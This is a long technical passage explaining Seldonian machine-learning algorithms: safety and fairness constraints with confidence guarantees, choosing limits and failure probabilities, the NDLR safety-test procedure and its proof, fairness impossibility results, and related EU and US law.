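B measures how strongly the data support the belief that θ is in the safe set S. It could come from a confidence bound on the harm that θ causes, in which case any one unsafe model passes with a probability of at most δ.

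The probability of returning an unsafe model is at most min(1, δ|Θ|) by Boole's inequality, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. In the worst case, no data set makes more than one unsafe model look safe. With δ = 0.05 and 20 unsafe models, every data set could then make exactly one of them look safe, and the algorithm would always return an unsafe model even though each check fails only 5% of the time. This is unlikely in practice, but the example of the 100 tumour models shows that independent errors are nearly as bad. Even in the résumé example, δ|Θ| gives no useful limit because there are infinitely many straight lines.

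Thomas and colleagues also object that the set of admitted models is random because it depends on the data, while a designer's goals are fixed. This objection is weaker, since a designer can pursue a fixed goal with methods that depend on the data.

Their main argument applies in the cases they name, where B is a likelihood or comes from a confidence bound. It doesn't apply if B is a Bayesian posterior probability and its prior is correct. In that case, whichever model the algorithm picks is safe with probability at least 1 − δ given the data, so searching among models doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the user has to supply the prior, which assigns a probability to every way the population might be, and the guarantee can fail if the prior is wrong.

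With a short list of models, stricter checks also solve the problem. For 100 models, the hospital could allow each unsafe model a 0.05% chance of passing instead of 5%, which would keep the total chance of an unsafe model passing to at most 5%. If passing means making no mistakes, each model would have to be tested on about 7,600 malignant tumours instead of about 3,000. This model-by-model correction is unworkable for a neural network with millions of parameters.

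The Seldonian condition avoids the problem because it applies to the model the algorithm returns. One way to satisfy the condition is to hold back part of the data and test only one model on it.

A separate line of theory also gives guarantees about the returned model. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) extends Valiant's notion of learnability to problems with constraints. A set of models is learnable in this sense if, given enough data, some procedure returns with probability 1 − δ a model that is close to the best possible and comes close to satisfying the constraints. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) restates this definition. Unlike the Seldonian condition, it requires the model to perform well. But it allows the model to exceed the limit slightly, and its guarantee holds only once the data set reaches a size that depends on the set of models. A Seldonian algorithm's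 guarantee must hold with any amount of data, which is possible because the algorithm may return No Solution Found.

### When a penalty is the better choice

A penalty fits into ordinary training software and adds little computation. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their regression algorithms are significantly slower than least squares and many multi-objective methods, mainly because the algorithms have to search for an accurate model that is also likely to pass the safety test. The slower speed caused no trouble in their experiments, but they say it could with very large data sets.

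Training with a penalty also always produces a model, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found. A hospital that already has a way of making the decision can then fall back on it. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable for users who have no fallback and must act anyway.

Some harms are also reasonable to trade against benefits. In type 1 diabetes, too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues argue that a new treatment policy should not be allowed to make this more common, however much it improves blood sugar control. High insulin levels over many years also have negative effects, but these are minor by comparison, and a doctor might well accept slightly more insulin for better control. A weight can express that preference, whereas a strict limit on insulin could rule out a good treatment to avoid a small harm.

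Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements but agree that penalties may suit softer preferences. They worry about users who treat a strict requirement as a preference without saying so. Others can see and challenge a decision to raise a limit from 0.1 to 0.2, but lowering λ can look like routine tuning. A developer who wants a language model never to give unsafe answers could end up with one that is slightly more helpful but gives a few unsafe answers, even though nobody decided to allow them.

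Users can also combine a penalty with a guarantee. With plenty of data, an algorithm that only has to keep the gap below ε tends to return a line with a gap just under ε, although most employers would prefer a smaller gap if the line were almost as accurate. Thomas and colleagues therefore built a version of their regression algorithm that adds a penalty to the objective and keeps the safety test. If the user chooses a poor λ, the algorithm may return a less accurate line or none at all, but the probability that it returns a line with a gap above ε stays at approximately δ or below.

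## Stating the unacceptable behaviour and setting the limits

The user of a Seldonian algorithm has to define g without being able to compute it for any model, so the designer has to provide an interface for defining it.

### From a worry to a formula

One interface asks the user for a sample statistic ĝ, which anyone can compute from a model and some records. The algorithm takes g to be its expected value:

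g(θ) = E[ĝ(θ, D)].

For missed diagnoses, ĝ can be 0.999 for each malignant tumour that the model labels benign and −0.001 for each one it recognises. If the model misses a share q of all malignant tumours, the average is 0.999q − 0.001(1 − q) = q − 0.001, which is the miss rate minus the hospital's 0.1% limit.

For the résumé example, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where d(θ) is the mean prediction error in group A minus the mean prediction error in group B.

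Thomas and colleagues pair each past applicant from group A with one from group B and subtract the second applicant's prediction error from the first's. The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the gap d(θ), meaning that it is right on average over many samples. Its absolute value is a biased estimate of |d(θ)|, because even if a model has no gap, the measured gap will be slightly above or below zero, which makes its absolute value positive on average. The algorithm therefore checks two constraints without absolute values, d(θ) ≤ ε and −d(θ) ≤ ε.

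A second interface lets the user type an expression. UMass Amherst gives the example

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1,

where FN[male] is the false negative rate among men, the share of true positives that the model misses. The hospital could type FN ≤ 0.001. Users can also type ratios, such as a requirement that neither group's false negative rate be more than 1.1 times the other's. Since a ratio of two measured rates is generally a biased estimate of the true ratio, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines the intervals into a bound on g.

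Some users can recognise harm but would struggle to write a formula for it. In an insulin example by Thomas and colleagues, a medical researcher only has to mark the days when a patient's blood sugar fell too low. The algorithm then defines g as how much more often such days occur than under the current treatment. More recent work on language models uses a learned measure of harm instead of such labels.

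Whichever interface they use, users have to be careful about which group a percentage limit refers to. Suppose 1% of tumours are malignant and the hospital limits missed cancers to 0.1% of all tumours instead of 0.1% of malignant ones. The model could then miss one cancer in ten and still meet the limit.

### Five definitions of fairness

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested five fairness definitions with a classifier that predicts whether a student's grade average will be at least 3.0. The original definitions require exact equality between groups, which no finite sample can establish, so each needed a limit. In the table, P is the share of a group that the model predicts will reach 3.0. FN is the share of students reaching 3.0 who the model predicted would fall below it. FP is the share of students below 3.0 who the model predicted would reach it. The subscripts w and m stand for women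 and men.

| Definition | g, with the limit used in 2019 | g for an invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 0.80 − min(P_w/P_m, P_m/P_w) | +0.02 |
| Demographic parity | abs(P_w − P_m) − 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Equal opportunity | abs(FN_w − FN_m) − 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Predictive equality | abs(FP_w − FP_m) − 0.20 | +0.03 |
| Equalised odds (adding the two gaps) | abs(FN_w − FN_m) + abs(FP_w − FP_m) − 0.35 | +0.03 |

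The invented classifier has a false negative rate of 30% for women and 15% for men, and a false positive rate of 20% for women and 43% for men. If 60% of women and 50% of men actually reach 3.0, it makes a positive prediction for 50% of women and 64% of men. The classifier is acceptable under demographic parity and equal opportunity but unacceptable under the other three definitions.

Equalised odds requires both error rates to match across groups, so whoever writes g has to decide how to combine the two gaps. Adding them lets a model offset a large gap in one rate with a small gap in the other, which limiting the larger gap would prevent.

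Disparate impact and demographic parity compare the same two rates but can give opposite results when the rates are low. If a university admits 10% of men and 1% of women, the difference is 0.09, which meets the demographic parity limit of 0.15, but the ratio is 0.1, which fails the disparate impact minimum of 0.8. Neither definition depends on whether the predictions are correct, so a model that picks the best men and chooses women at random can satisfy both. The other three definitions compare errors, which requires records of the true outcome.

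When there are more than two groups, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) measures unfairness under demographic parity by the largest difference between any two of them. With six groups, the limit has to hold for all 15 pairs.

### Choosing ε

Thomas and colleagues chose the limits in the table for illustration and say that the application should normally determine them. When they predicted the grade averages themselves, they set ε to 0.05 grade points, whereas ordinary least squares produced a gap of 0.28. A university could judge whether 0.05 is small enough by counting how many applicants would cross its admission threshold if their predictions changed by that amount.

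The main reason to set a strict ε is that the algorithm may use the whole allowance, so users should choose a gap they would accept in practice. However, a strict limit usually lowers accuracy and requires more data, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found more often. The existing way of making decisions then stays in place, and it may be worse than the rejected model. For example, if admissions officers currently have a gap of 0.3, rejecting a model with a gap of 0.06 leaves applicants with the larger gap.

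One way to account for this is to measure harm relative to current practice, as in the insulin example. The user then doesn't have to justify an absolute number, but this allows whatever harm current practice already causes.

The framework lets the user set ε, but the user is often the party that gains from a loose limit. An employer, for example, saves money with a more accurate model, while the model's bias harms applicants. There is a good case for giving a regulator or representatives of the people affected a say in the limit. Statisticians can advise on which limits the data could support, but they have no special knowledge of how many missed cancers are acceptable. Whoever chooses the limit should do so before training, because if a user tries three limits in turn on the same data, each with δ = 0.05, and stops when one succeeds, the probability of getting a model that breaks its limit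 can be as high as 15%.

### Choosing δ

Thomas and colleagues used δ = 0.05 in their fairness experiments, which is conventional in statistics but has no particular connection to the harm in question. A smaller value makes sense when a violation would be severe, hard to notice or impossible to reverse, or when training happens often. A hospital that retrains its tumour model every month for five years runs the algorithm 60 times, and at δ = 0.05 it could expect up to three unsafe models.

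Lowering δ requires relatively little extra test data. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for computing bounds, going from 0.05 to 0.005 requires about 1.8 times as much data, while halving the margin between a model's true gap and the limit requires four times as much.

δ doesn't restrict how far a model can exceed the limit, so a user can add a second constraint for severe violations. The hospital could require a miss rate below 0.1% with δ = 0.05 and a miss rate below 1% with δ = 0.001.

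When several constraints have to hold together, the usual method divides δ among them, which by Boole's inequality keeps the probability that at least one fails at or below δ. For example, if δ is 0.05 and there are five constraints, each gets 0.01. Thomas and colleagues do this for the gap in mean errors, testing d(θ) ≤ ε and −d(θ) ≤ ε at δ/2 each.

Dividing δ among the constraints is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose the algorithm tests a single candidate on fresh data and returns it only if it passes every test. If the candidate's d(θ) is above ε, the algorithm can return it only if it passes the test of d(θ) ≤ ε by chance. The probability of this is at most δ even if that test uses all of δ, and adding another test can't increase it. The same reasoning works for any number of constraints. However, the algorithm does have to divide δ when it combines several estimates into one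 bound. For disparate impact, it computes an interval for each group's rate, and the bound on the ratio can be wrong if either interval is.

### Averages and individuals

The constraints so far limit averages over a population or a group, so a model can satisfy them while badly harming some people. Suppose 100,000 malignant tumours include 50 of a rare type, and the model misses all 50 along with 30 of the others. Its miss rate is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%, within the limit of 0.1%, even though it fails every patient with the rare type.

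The hospital could write a separate g for the rare type if it knew that the type existed and recorded it. A limit of 0.1% would again require about 3,000 tumours of that type without a mistake. Only one malignant tumour in 2,000 is of the rare type, so the hospital would need records of about six million malignant tumours. A limit of 5% would require only 59 rare tumours without a mistake, or about 118,000 malignant tumours in total.

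Errors can also cancel within a group. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger women, and the employer's model rates the older women 0.3 points too low and the younger women 0.3 points too high. If its predictions for men are right on average, the gap d is zero. A constraint for each age group would expose the problem, but ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 subgroups, most of which would have few records.

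Some of the fairness definitions that Thomas and colleagues list are about individuals. Causal fairness requires the same prediction for any two people who differ only in the protected attribute, such as race. Metric fairness requires similar predictions for similar people, so somebody has to define a measure of similarity, which can be as contentious as defining fairness itself. Metric fairness also allows exceptions, because it requires similar predictions only on average.

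In the insulin example, each record describes one day, and the guarantee applies to a particular patient's average across days. Other patients' good results therefore can't offset harm to this one, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a single dangerous day.

### Definitions that cannot hold together

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. This property is called predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are compatible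 and closely linked.

Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, and let PPV be the share of its high-risk defendants who reoffend. The tool correctly gives a high-risk rating to a share p(1 − FN) of the group. For each correct high-risk rating, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FP = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FN).

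If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they can't also have the same FP and the same FN, unless the tool makes no false positives or never identifies a reoffender. In the data from Broward County, Florida, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If PPV is 60% and FN is 35% in both groups, FP is 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. To lower FP for Black defendants to 28% without changing PPV, the tool would have to miss 60% of Black reoffenders.

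Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a high or low rating. They consider three conditions:

- Within each group, a share z of the people with a score of z reoffend (calibration).
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
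- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The result doesn't depend on how anyone computes the scores, so it also applies to human judges.

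Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming very close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction. Looser limits can allow a compromise. In the numerical example above, predictive parity holds exactly, the false negative rates are equal, and the false positive rates differ by 17 percentage points, which is within the limit of 0.20 that Thomas and colleagues used for predictive equality.

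Other conflicts are too large to resolve with any reasonable limit. Suppose the employer in the résumé example wants both the mean errors and the mean predictions to differ by at most 0.1 between the groups. The mean aptitude in group A is 2 points higher than in group B, so the gap in mean predictions is always d + 2, where d is the gap in mean errors. If d is between −0.1 and 0.1, the mean predictions differ by at least 1.9, so no model can meet both demands.

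If every model breaks at least one constraint, Thomas and colleagues say that a Seldonian algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability. This follows from the guarantee, since an algorithm with a joint failure probability of δ can then return a model for at most a fraction δ of data sets. The same result can also mean that the user has too little data, and Luo and colleagues give the example of ε, δ and the data set all being very small. A user who still gets No Solution Found with ten times as much data has some reason to suspect that the constraints contradict each other, though a poor search for candidate models could also be the cause.

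An algorithm may also meet demanding constraints with a useless model. A classifier that predicts a high grade average for every student satisfies all five definitions in the table, since the rates they compare are the same for both groups. Users can rule this out by adding a constraint on minimum accuracy. The constraints may then be impossible to satisfy together, in which case the algorithm should return No Solution Found.

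### Whether a formula can express the harm

Critics can object that even a well-chosen g misses what is wrong with a decision. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and shows that the effect of an error depends on how people use the prediction. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, a higher false positive rate for one group means more undeserved punishment. If the rating gives access to a support programme, the same gap gives that group more help. A g that uses only error rates has the same value in both cases.

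A rejected applicant may object that nobody listened to her explanation, or that the employer judged her by other people's records. Making the error rates more equal wouldn't address either complaint, and a certificate of fairness might make it harder for her to get a hearing.

Thomas and colleagues don't claim that their measure of discrimination covers every form of it, and they leave the definition to the user. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package for training such models, lets data scientists choose a definition for each application and add new ones. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers impose their own idea of fairness on everyone. But it doesn't help with wrongs that no statistic captures, and it relies on users to choose well. A company whose model satisfies two of the five definitions could constrain only those two and advertise the guarantee.

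Researchers at UMass Amherst hope that future interfaces will let people describe undesirable behaviour in ordinary language or by demonstration. That would help people who can't write formulas, but the system would still have to translate the description into a function g, and users would need a way to check that g matches what they meant.

### What the law asks

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, providers must test these systems before placing them on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026,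 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

Article 9 doesn't specify a metric, a numerical threshold or a confidence level. A Seldonian g fits the wording well, since the user must choose the metric and the limit in advance. But a hospital could also set a limit of 0.1% on missed cancers, measure a rate of 0.09% in one test and argue that it had met a probabilistic threshold, without calculating how likely an unsafe model was to pass the test.

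US employment law has used the 80% rule, under which the hiring rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. An employer that hires 50% of its male applicants should therefore hire at least 40% of its female applicants. Thomas and colleagues trace the rule to a Californian advisory committee in 1971, and it is the source of the 0.80 in their disparate impact constraint. Federal agencies included the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978.

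The ratio doesn't come with a confidence level, which matters for small employers. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and each applicant has a 50% chance of being hired regardless of sex. The lower hiring rate will still be less than 80% of the higher one about 46% of the time. An employer that discriminates can also meet the 80% rule by chance.

The Guidelines may soon disappear. The US Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its federal hiring rules, citing a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 which concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful because they encourage race-conscious decisions (OPM, 2026). On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) submitted a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines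 on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's version was still in effect for private employers then, and the agency planned for the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027.

Employers could still face claims over hiring methods that disadvantage one group. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that this liability comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the withdrawal doesn't change. If a plaintiff shows that a hiring method disadvantages a group, the employer must prove that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. A guarantee about the ratio of hiring rates could help show that the disadvantage is small, but not that the method is related to the job. The Justice Department's reasoning could also put employers at risk if they train a hiring model with a constraint on race, since the training uses race even if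 the model doesn't.

The EEOC also plans to propose that employers no longer have to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Without these records, an employer couldn't test any of the five fairness constraints for those groups.

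## Training with a built-in safety test

Once the user has chosen g and δ, the algorithm has to use a single data set both to find an accurate model and to show that the model is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues split the data, choosing a model with one part and testing it on the rest. Their simplest example, non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR), fits a line like the one in the résumé example while limiting the gap d between the two groups' mean errors.

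### The algorithm step by step

The user gives NDLR the records, the limit ε, the failure probability δ and the largest error b that a prediction can have. NDLR then does the following:

1. It splits the records into D₁, with 20% of them, and D₂, with the other 80%.
2. It uses D₁ to choose a single line, the candidate θc.
3. It estimates d(θc) from pairs of applicants in D₂, as described earlier. Adding a margin for sampling error gives upper confidence bounds on d(θc) and −d(θc), each of which may fail with probability δ/2.
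4. If both bounds are at most ε, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A quasi-Seldonian version, QNDLR, uses Student's t-test instead. The t-test usually gives a much smaller margin but relies on averages being normally distributed.

Suppose the employer has records of 10,000 applicants and runs QNDLR with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The test uses 8,000 records, or about 4,000 pairs. For a line with a slope close to 1, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1.39, so the margin is 1.96 × 1.39/√4,000, or about 0.043. If the candidate line's measured gap is 0.05, the upper bound is 0.093 and QNDLR returns the line. If the measured gap is 0.07, the bound is 0.113 and QNDLR returns no line, even though the measured gap is below the limit of 0.1. With 1,000 records, the margin alone would be about 0.14, so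 even a line with no measured gap would fail.

The employer has to use the candidate model exactly as the algorithm returns it. Practitioners often retrain a model on all their data after testing it, but here that would produce a new model that nobody has tested.

### Choosing a candidate that can pass

The safety test protects applicants from a bad candidate, but a bad candidate leaves the employer with nothing. If NDLR simply fitted a least-squares line to D₁, the line would have a gap of about 0.67 and would practically never pass. NDLR therefore uses D₁ to predict how each line would do in the coming test. The designer knows which formula the test will use and how many records it will have, so the only unknown is what those records contain. In QNDLR the prediction is

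predicted bound = (measured gap on D₁) + 2 × (margin expected on D₂).

The factor of 2 is a precaution. Luo and colleagues, who use the same factor, explain that the search repeatedly computes bounds on D₁ for different models. It therefore tends to choose a model whose measured unfairness is low partly by luck, and that luck won't recur in the test data. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) also double the margin in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, whether they use Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test.

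The search then minimises a cost with two cases:

- If the predicted bound is at most ε, the cost is the line's mean squared error on D₁.
- If the predicted bound is above ε, the cost is b² plus the amount by which the bound exceeds ε.

No prediction is off by more than b, so no line has a mean squared error above b². The value being minimized is therefore higher for every line expected to fail the test than for any line expected to pass. Among the lines expected to fail, this value falls as the predicted bound approaches the limit, so gradient descent, the search method Thomas and colleagues used, can move towards acceptable lines. If no line has a good enough predicted bound, the algorithm tests the line with the lowest predicted bound.

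The published formulas are less cautious than they look. They compute the expected margin as if each record in D₂ provided one measurement, but the test pairs the records and so has at most half as many measurements. Margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so QNDLR's doubled margin is at most 1.41 times the real one. In the 2019 supplement, NDLR doesn't double its margin, so its predicted margin is smaller than the real one, although the supplement describes it as a deliberate over-prediction. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues makes NDLR's predicted margin √2 times as wide, which is correct when the groups are equally large. The predicted margin doesn't affect the guarantee, but if it is too small, No Solution Found becomes more common.

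How much the choice of candidate matters can be worked out for the employer with 10,000 records, using a normal approximation:

| How the algorithm chooses the line from D₁ | Chance that the line passes QNDLR's test | Typical mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | practically 0% | 0.67 |
| Most accurate line with a measured gap of at most 0.1 | 19% | 0.91 |
| Most accurate line whose predicted bound is at most 0.1, using the real margin | 49% | 0.95 |
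| The same, using QNDLR's margin (1.41 times the real one) | 61% | 0.96 |
| The same, using twice the real margin | 73% | 0.99 |

With the real margin, the chosen line has only about an even chance of passing the safety test. The search picks the line that should just barely pass, and the gap measured on D₂ is about as likely to be larger than predicted as smaller. A wider margin makes passing more likely but slightly reduces accuracy.

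This is why designers have to develop the training and the test together. An employer could add a safety test on held-back data to any existing fairness method, and the guarantee would be just as valid. But the employer would usually get No Solution Found, because the method would aim for a measured gap of 0.1 and a line needs a measured gap below about 0.057 to pass. With the t-test, the margin also depends on how much a model's errors vary. A search that accounts for this can select a model with steadier errors, because showing that it is safe takes less data.

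The 20/80 split is also a design choice. A larger D₂ makes the margin smaller, while a larger D₁ gives a better candidate and a more reliable prediction. For this employer, an even split would raise QNDLR's chance of returning a line from 61% to 67%. The guarantee holds for any split, as long as the user doesn't choose it by looking at which one succeeds.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let U be the upper confidence bound on g(θc) that the algorithm computes from D₂. For the résumé example, this is the larger of the two bounds on the gap, minus ε. The algorithm returns the candidate only if U ≤ 0. Weber and colleagues prove the guarantee for their classifier in a few lines, and the same argument works for NDLR:

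Pr( g(a(D)) > 0 ) = Pr( g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0 ) ≤ Pr( g(θc) > U ) ≤ δ.

The equality holds because No Solution Found counts as acceptable, so the algorithm can fail only by returning an unsafe candidate, and it returns a candidate only if U ≤ 0. The first inequality holds because if g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0, then U < g(θc). The last inequality holds because U is a valid upper bound on g(θc), so it falls below g(θc) with probability at most δ.

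The proof also uses the independence of D₁ and D₂ in the last inequality. Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test apply to a model that doesn't depend on the test data. Given D₁, the candidate is fixed and D₂ is still a fresh random sample from the population, so the bound on that candidate fails with probability at most δ. This holds for every possible D₁, so it also holds on average over all of them.

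If the algorithm chose and tested the model on the same records, the argument would no longer hold. Suppose the employer used a very flexible model that memorised the aptitude of every past applicant. Its errors on those records would all be zero, and so would its measured gap and the t-test's margin. It would pass the test however large its gap was among new applicants. Reuse is much less dangerous for a straight line, which has too few adjustable numbers to memorise the records, but a guarantee has to hold for whatever models the user trains. Overlap between the parts can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a patient has two tumours and the hospital puts one tumour's record in each part, the test records are no longer independent of the training records.

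The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the candidate, so it holds even if Θ is infinite or the search has bugs. The algorithm tests only one model on D₂, which avoids the problem described earlier, where the chance of returning an unsafe model could grow to δ|Θ|. Luo and colleagues don't let their algorithm test another candidate when one fails, because each further test on the same data would give an unsafe model another chance to pass.

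### The share of runs and the share of returned models

The guarantee covers all runs, including those that return no model, so the share of returned models that are unsafe can be well above δ. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the same algorithm on their own data with δ = 0.05, and 800 get an unsafe candidate while 200 get a safe one. The safety test passes 5% of the unsafe candidates (40 models) and, because the hospitals have little data, only 30% of the safe ones (60 models). The guarantee holds because only 4% of all runs return an unsafe model, but 40% of the hospitals that receive a model receive an unsafe one.

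If an algorithm returns a model with probability r, the share of returned models that are unsafe can be as high as δ/r. For δ = 0.05, this maximum is 5.6% if the algorithm returns a model in 90% of runs and 50% if it does so in 10%. If r is no larger than δ, every returned model could be unsafe. Researchers sometimes overlook this. For example, Luo and colleagues write that any model learned by an algorithm with such a guarantee has at least a 1 − δ probability of being fair, which doesn't follow when the algorithm can return No Solution Found.

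Without extra assumptions, no algorithm can offer the stronger guarantee that, for every population, at most 5% of the returned models are unsafe, unless it never returns a model. For some populations, every model in Θ may be unsafe, so any model the algorithm returns is unsafe, however rarely it returns one. A guarantee that counts all runs can still hold in that case, because it only requires the algorithm to return models rarely enough.

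The share of returned models that are unsafe is often far below δ/r. With the 10,000 applicants, about 9% of QNDLR's candidates have a gap above 0.1. An unsafe line passes with a probability of at most 2.5%, since only the bound on the side where it breaks the limit has to fail. So at most about 0.2% of runs return an unsafe line. Since 61% of runs return a line, fewer than 0.4% of the returned lines are unsafe. The imaginary hospitals did so badly because most of their candidates were unsafe and few of the safe ones passed. Good candidate selection therefore makes a returned model more likely to be safe, even though the proof doesn't depend on it. The employer can't calculate these percentages, because they depend on the true distribution of applicants.

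### When the algorithm returns nothing

Thomas and colleagues treat No Solution Found (NSF) as an element of Θ and require that g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint has g(NSF) > 0, which looks like a misprint, since returning NSF would then always violate the constraint.) Without the option to return NSF, there might be no Seldonian algorithm for a user with too little data.

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns No Solution Found is Seldonian for every g and every δ, so the word "Seldonian" alone is no evidence that an algorithm is useful. Thomas and colleagues rule out such an algorithm through the objective f, which should give it a low score, so the designer has a reason to look for one that refuses less often.

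An algorithm that often returns a model can still lose accuracy by being much stricter than the user asked. Luo and colleagues trained models that convert people's records into a form that other models can use, and limited the resulting difference in positive predictions between men and women to 0.2. A strict guarantee required a very conservative bound. Their algorithm returned a model in every trial, but the difference stayed close to zero and predictions based on the converted records were relatively poor.

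A better requirement is consistency. Weber and colleagues call an algorithm consistent if, whenever an acceptable model exists, the probability that it returns one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They prove that their classifier, ELF, is consistent. With more data, the margins shrink towards zero, so both the predicted bound and the bound in the test approach the true value of g. Eventually the search stops choosing unsafe candidates, and a candidate with g clearly below zero passes the test.

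The proof assumes that at least one model has g strictly below zero. If the best available model had g exactly at zero, it would be acceptable, but it could pass only when the upper bound was at or below the true value, which happens with a probability of about δ or less, however much data the user collects. Weber and colleagues also assume that g and the loss change smoothly enough from one model to the next, and that the measured loss approaches the true one. They call these assumptions mild.

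However, the proof also assumes that the candidate minimizes the cost function over all of Θ. Gradient descent can't guarantee this for a neural network, so a real search might keep proposing models that fail even though better ones exist. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. The classifier predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and such predictions might influence who receives financial aid. The constraints required that a new classifier leave neither Black nor White people worse off on average than the existing one did, each with δ = 0.1. The researchers generated the later outcomes from a formula so they could vary how strongly the predictions affected those outcomes.

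When the effect was strong, ELF returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records and returned one in 91% of runs with 4,096 records. None of the classifiers it returned in 500 trials broke a constraint. With 1,000 records, ELF's classifiers were 83% accurate, while competing methods exceeded 90%. Ordinary logistic regression and two established fairness methods always returned a classifier, but never one that met both constraints. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the established methods, because Weber and colleagues ran them with the fairness definitions they were built for, not with the constraints on later outcomes.

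ELF returned a classifier less often when predictions had a weaker effect on later outcomes, because the effect was harder to distinguish from noise. If predictions had no effect, every classifier would be acceptable, because it would leave people exactly as well off as the existing one. But g would be zero for each, so ELF would almost always return No Solution Found.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the candidate was harmful. In the example with 10,000 applicants, QNDLR returns nothing in 39% of runs, and nearly four in five of the lines it rejects are within the limit.

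### Too little data

Thomas and colleagues argue that when a small data set leads to No Solution Found, the lack of data is no reason to go back to ordinary least squares, which comes without any guarantee. The employer could instead collect more records, switch from Hoeffding's inequality to the t-test and accept an approximate guarantee, or keep making decisions as before.

Thomas and colleagues also mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm may return any model that a third party could not show to be unsafe using the same data. NDLR, by contrast, returns a line only if the data show that its gap is below ε. An algorithm that follows the weaker standard can return a model with any amount of data, but with very little data it rules out almost nothing. With 20 applicants, the confidence interval around the least-squares line's gap of 0.67 would usually extend about 0.75 in each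 direction, so nobody could show that the line breaks a limit of 0.1. The standard might protect the employer from an accusation of negligence, but it would do little for the applicants. Thomas and colleagues don't consider its guarantees satisfying either.

### Falling back on the existing system

The existing system that a user falls back on can be a doctor's judgement, an old scoring table or a committee. It doesn't have to be the kind of model the algorithm searches over.

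Some users have no such system. During an outbreak of a new disease, a hospital with too few beds has to decide whom to admit, even if it has no established rule and too few records to train a safe model. It could choose a default before training, such as having two senior doctors decide, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the default.

A harmful existing system is a more serious problem, because the convention that g(NSF) is zero or below treats No Solution Found as safe even when it leaves that system in use. Thomas and colleagues restrict their approach mainly to problems where returning No Solution Found does not lead to unacceptable behaviour. Suppose the hospital whose cost-prediction tool passed over sicker Black patients tries to train a fairer replacement. If the algorithm returns No Solution Found for 90% of possible data sets, the hospital keeps the biased tool in those cases, and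 its patients have at least a 90% chance of continuing to face unacceptable treatment. The algorithm still satisfies its guarantee with δ = 0.05, because the guarantee covers only new models and not whichever system the hospital ends up using.

The hospital can partly correct for this by computing g for the existing tool as well. It didn't use these records to build the tool, so it can test the tool on all of them. If the lower confidence bound on the tool's g is above zero, the hospital has strong evidence that the tool is unacceptable, and No Solution Found is no reason to keep using it. The hospital might then suspend the tool and let doctors review the patients' files, or it might adopt the failed candidate, whose measured harm is much lower. Adopting the candidate may well be best for the patients, but the hospital could not claim that the model came with a safety guarantee.

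## Choosing the statistical bound and counting the data it needs

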